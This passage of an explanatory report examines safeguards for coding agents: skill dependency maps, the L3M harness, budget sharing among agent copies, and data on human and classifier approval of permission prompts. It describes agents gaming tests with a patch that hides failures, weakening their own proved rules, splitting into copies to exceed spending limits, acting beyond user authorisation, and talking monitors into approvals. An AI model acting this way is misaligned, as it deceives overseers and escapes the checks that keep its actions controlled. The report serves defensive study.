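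The map also has to be complete, which will be difficult with current skills. Zhu and Wang's ClosureBound study examined 549 public skills, of which 526 included files besides SKILL.md. Only 21 of these named every such file exactly. The study also found 67 skills with links that led outside their own folders, and no skill listed its dependencies in its header.

ClosureBound gave the expected answer in 40 prepared cases, and an automated search of 84,608 possible states found no violation of its rules. These tests used a simplified model of the system without live agents or services, so they don't show how often ClosureBound would interrupt real work.

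An agent that changes itself could be interrupted often. If the map includes the agent's memory, every new note cancels its permission to make payments. Leaving the memory out avoids this, but a bad note can then influence a payment without changing the hash. The limits on recipient and amount would still apply, so they may protect a frequently changing agent better than the hash does.

### L3M: new tools without new access

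*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) is an agent harness written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. It lets an agent write its own tools but gives those tools no access beyond the agent's own.

Suppose an agent often searches a project for unfinished work. It can write a small program to do this, and the harness will add the program to the available tools if it passes a check. The program must declare what access it needs, such as reading files, and it receives only the access tokens the agent already holds. A program that tries to fetch a web page without declaring network access fails the check.

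L3M's threat model assumes that malicious text has already taken control of the AI model. The protections are meant to limit what the hijacked model can do, but it can still misuse any access a person has granted it.

L3M also has a rule similar to the approval design above. An agent may edit a Makefile, a file of commands for building and testing a project, but only a person can approve it. The approval covers the hash of the Makefile and of the scripts it calls. Any edit cancels the approval, and L3M does not run the new version until a person approves it.

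The proofs cover individual checks in the harness, not everything that happens in a session, and they don't show that a patch is correct. A change that breaks a proved rule will not build, but Eisenach and colleagues note that an agent allowed to improve L3M itself could weaken the rule so that the proof succeeds again. They recommend that someone other than the agent control the rules and the evaluation.

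Limiting the test runner's access would not solve the problem with the retry patch. The runner needs only to read the project, run the tests and print "pass" or "fail", and it can print a misleading "pass" with those same permissions. The harm comes later, when a developer or an automatic release job relies on the result. Even a test runner with very little access therefore needs independent testing.

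The restrictions also reduce what the agent can do. Eisenach and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work:

| Setup | Tasks solved in at least one attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a command shell | 41.7% |
| L3M with only reversible or tightly limited tools | 27.0% |
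| The same, without self-written tools | 24.3% |

Without the shell, L3M had about a third fewer successes. Self-written tools raised the score by 2.7 percentage points, or one task out of 37. Claude Code's lead over L3M with a shell is probably due more to L3M's lack of tuning than to its limits on access.

Limits on one agent can also fail when it makes copies of itself. If an agent that may spend €100 creates two new versions and each inherits the limit, together they can spend €200. Zhu and Wang address this by making the new versions share what remains of the original budget. Restoring an old version doesn't restore money it has already spent. Their prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases, including when they repeated the cases around an edit made by the Darwin Gödel Machine. It did not use real signatures or confirm who was making each request, so the tests covered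 the rules and not a complete defence.

### How much a person's approval is worth

The retry patch and L3M's Makefiles both need a person's approval, and people approve most requests from coding agents. Anthropic's article about auto mode reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

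Neither figure shows how many dangerous requests people approve. If only one prompt in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

The newer article reports a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

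The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier also did worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user had authorised, missing 17% of them. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of important infrastructure.

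The experiment also shows that a second approver can add little. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and people caught only six of them. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Requiring both approvals would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through only from 11.0% to 10.4%. Separate keys would prevent either approver from signing for the other, but a hurried developer could still approve a patch without reading it.

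Asking people fewer questions may help. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that users read plans more closely, but the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because they may reject a plan when they prefer a different solution.

L3M reduces the number of questions put to a person by having a second AI model discuss risky commands with the agent first. In the Terminal-Bench tests, the two failed to agree on 2.4% of the reviewed commands, which a person would have had to judge. The discussions increased model calls by about 85%, and a person would never see a dangerous command that both models wrongly considered safe.

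Approval decisions also depend on what the approver sees. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from the classifier so that Claude cannot talk it into approving a bad action. A developer reviewing the retry patch could likewise read the changed lines and the test service's report before the agent's explanation. The drop from 30% to 2.7% in reported failures would be much harder to overlook than a prompt asking permission to edit run_tests.sh.
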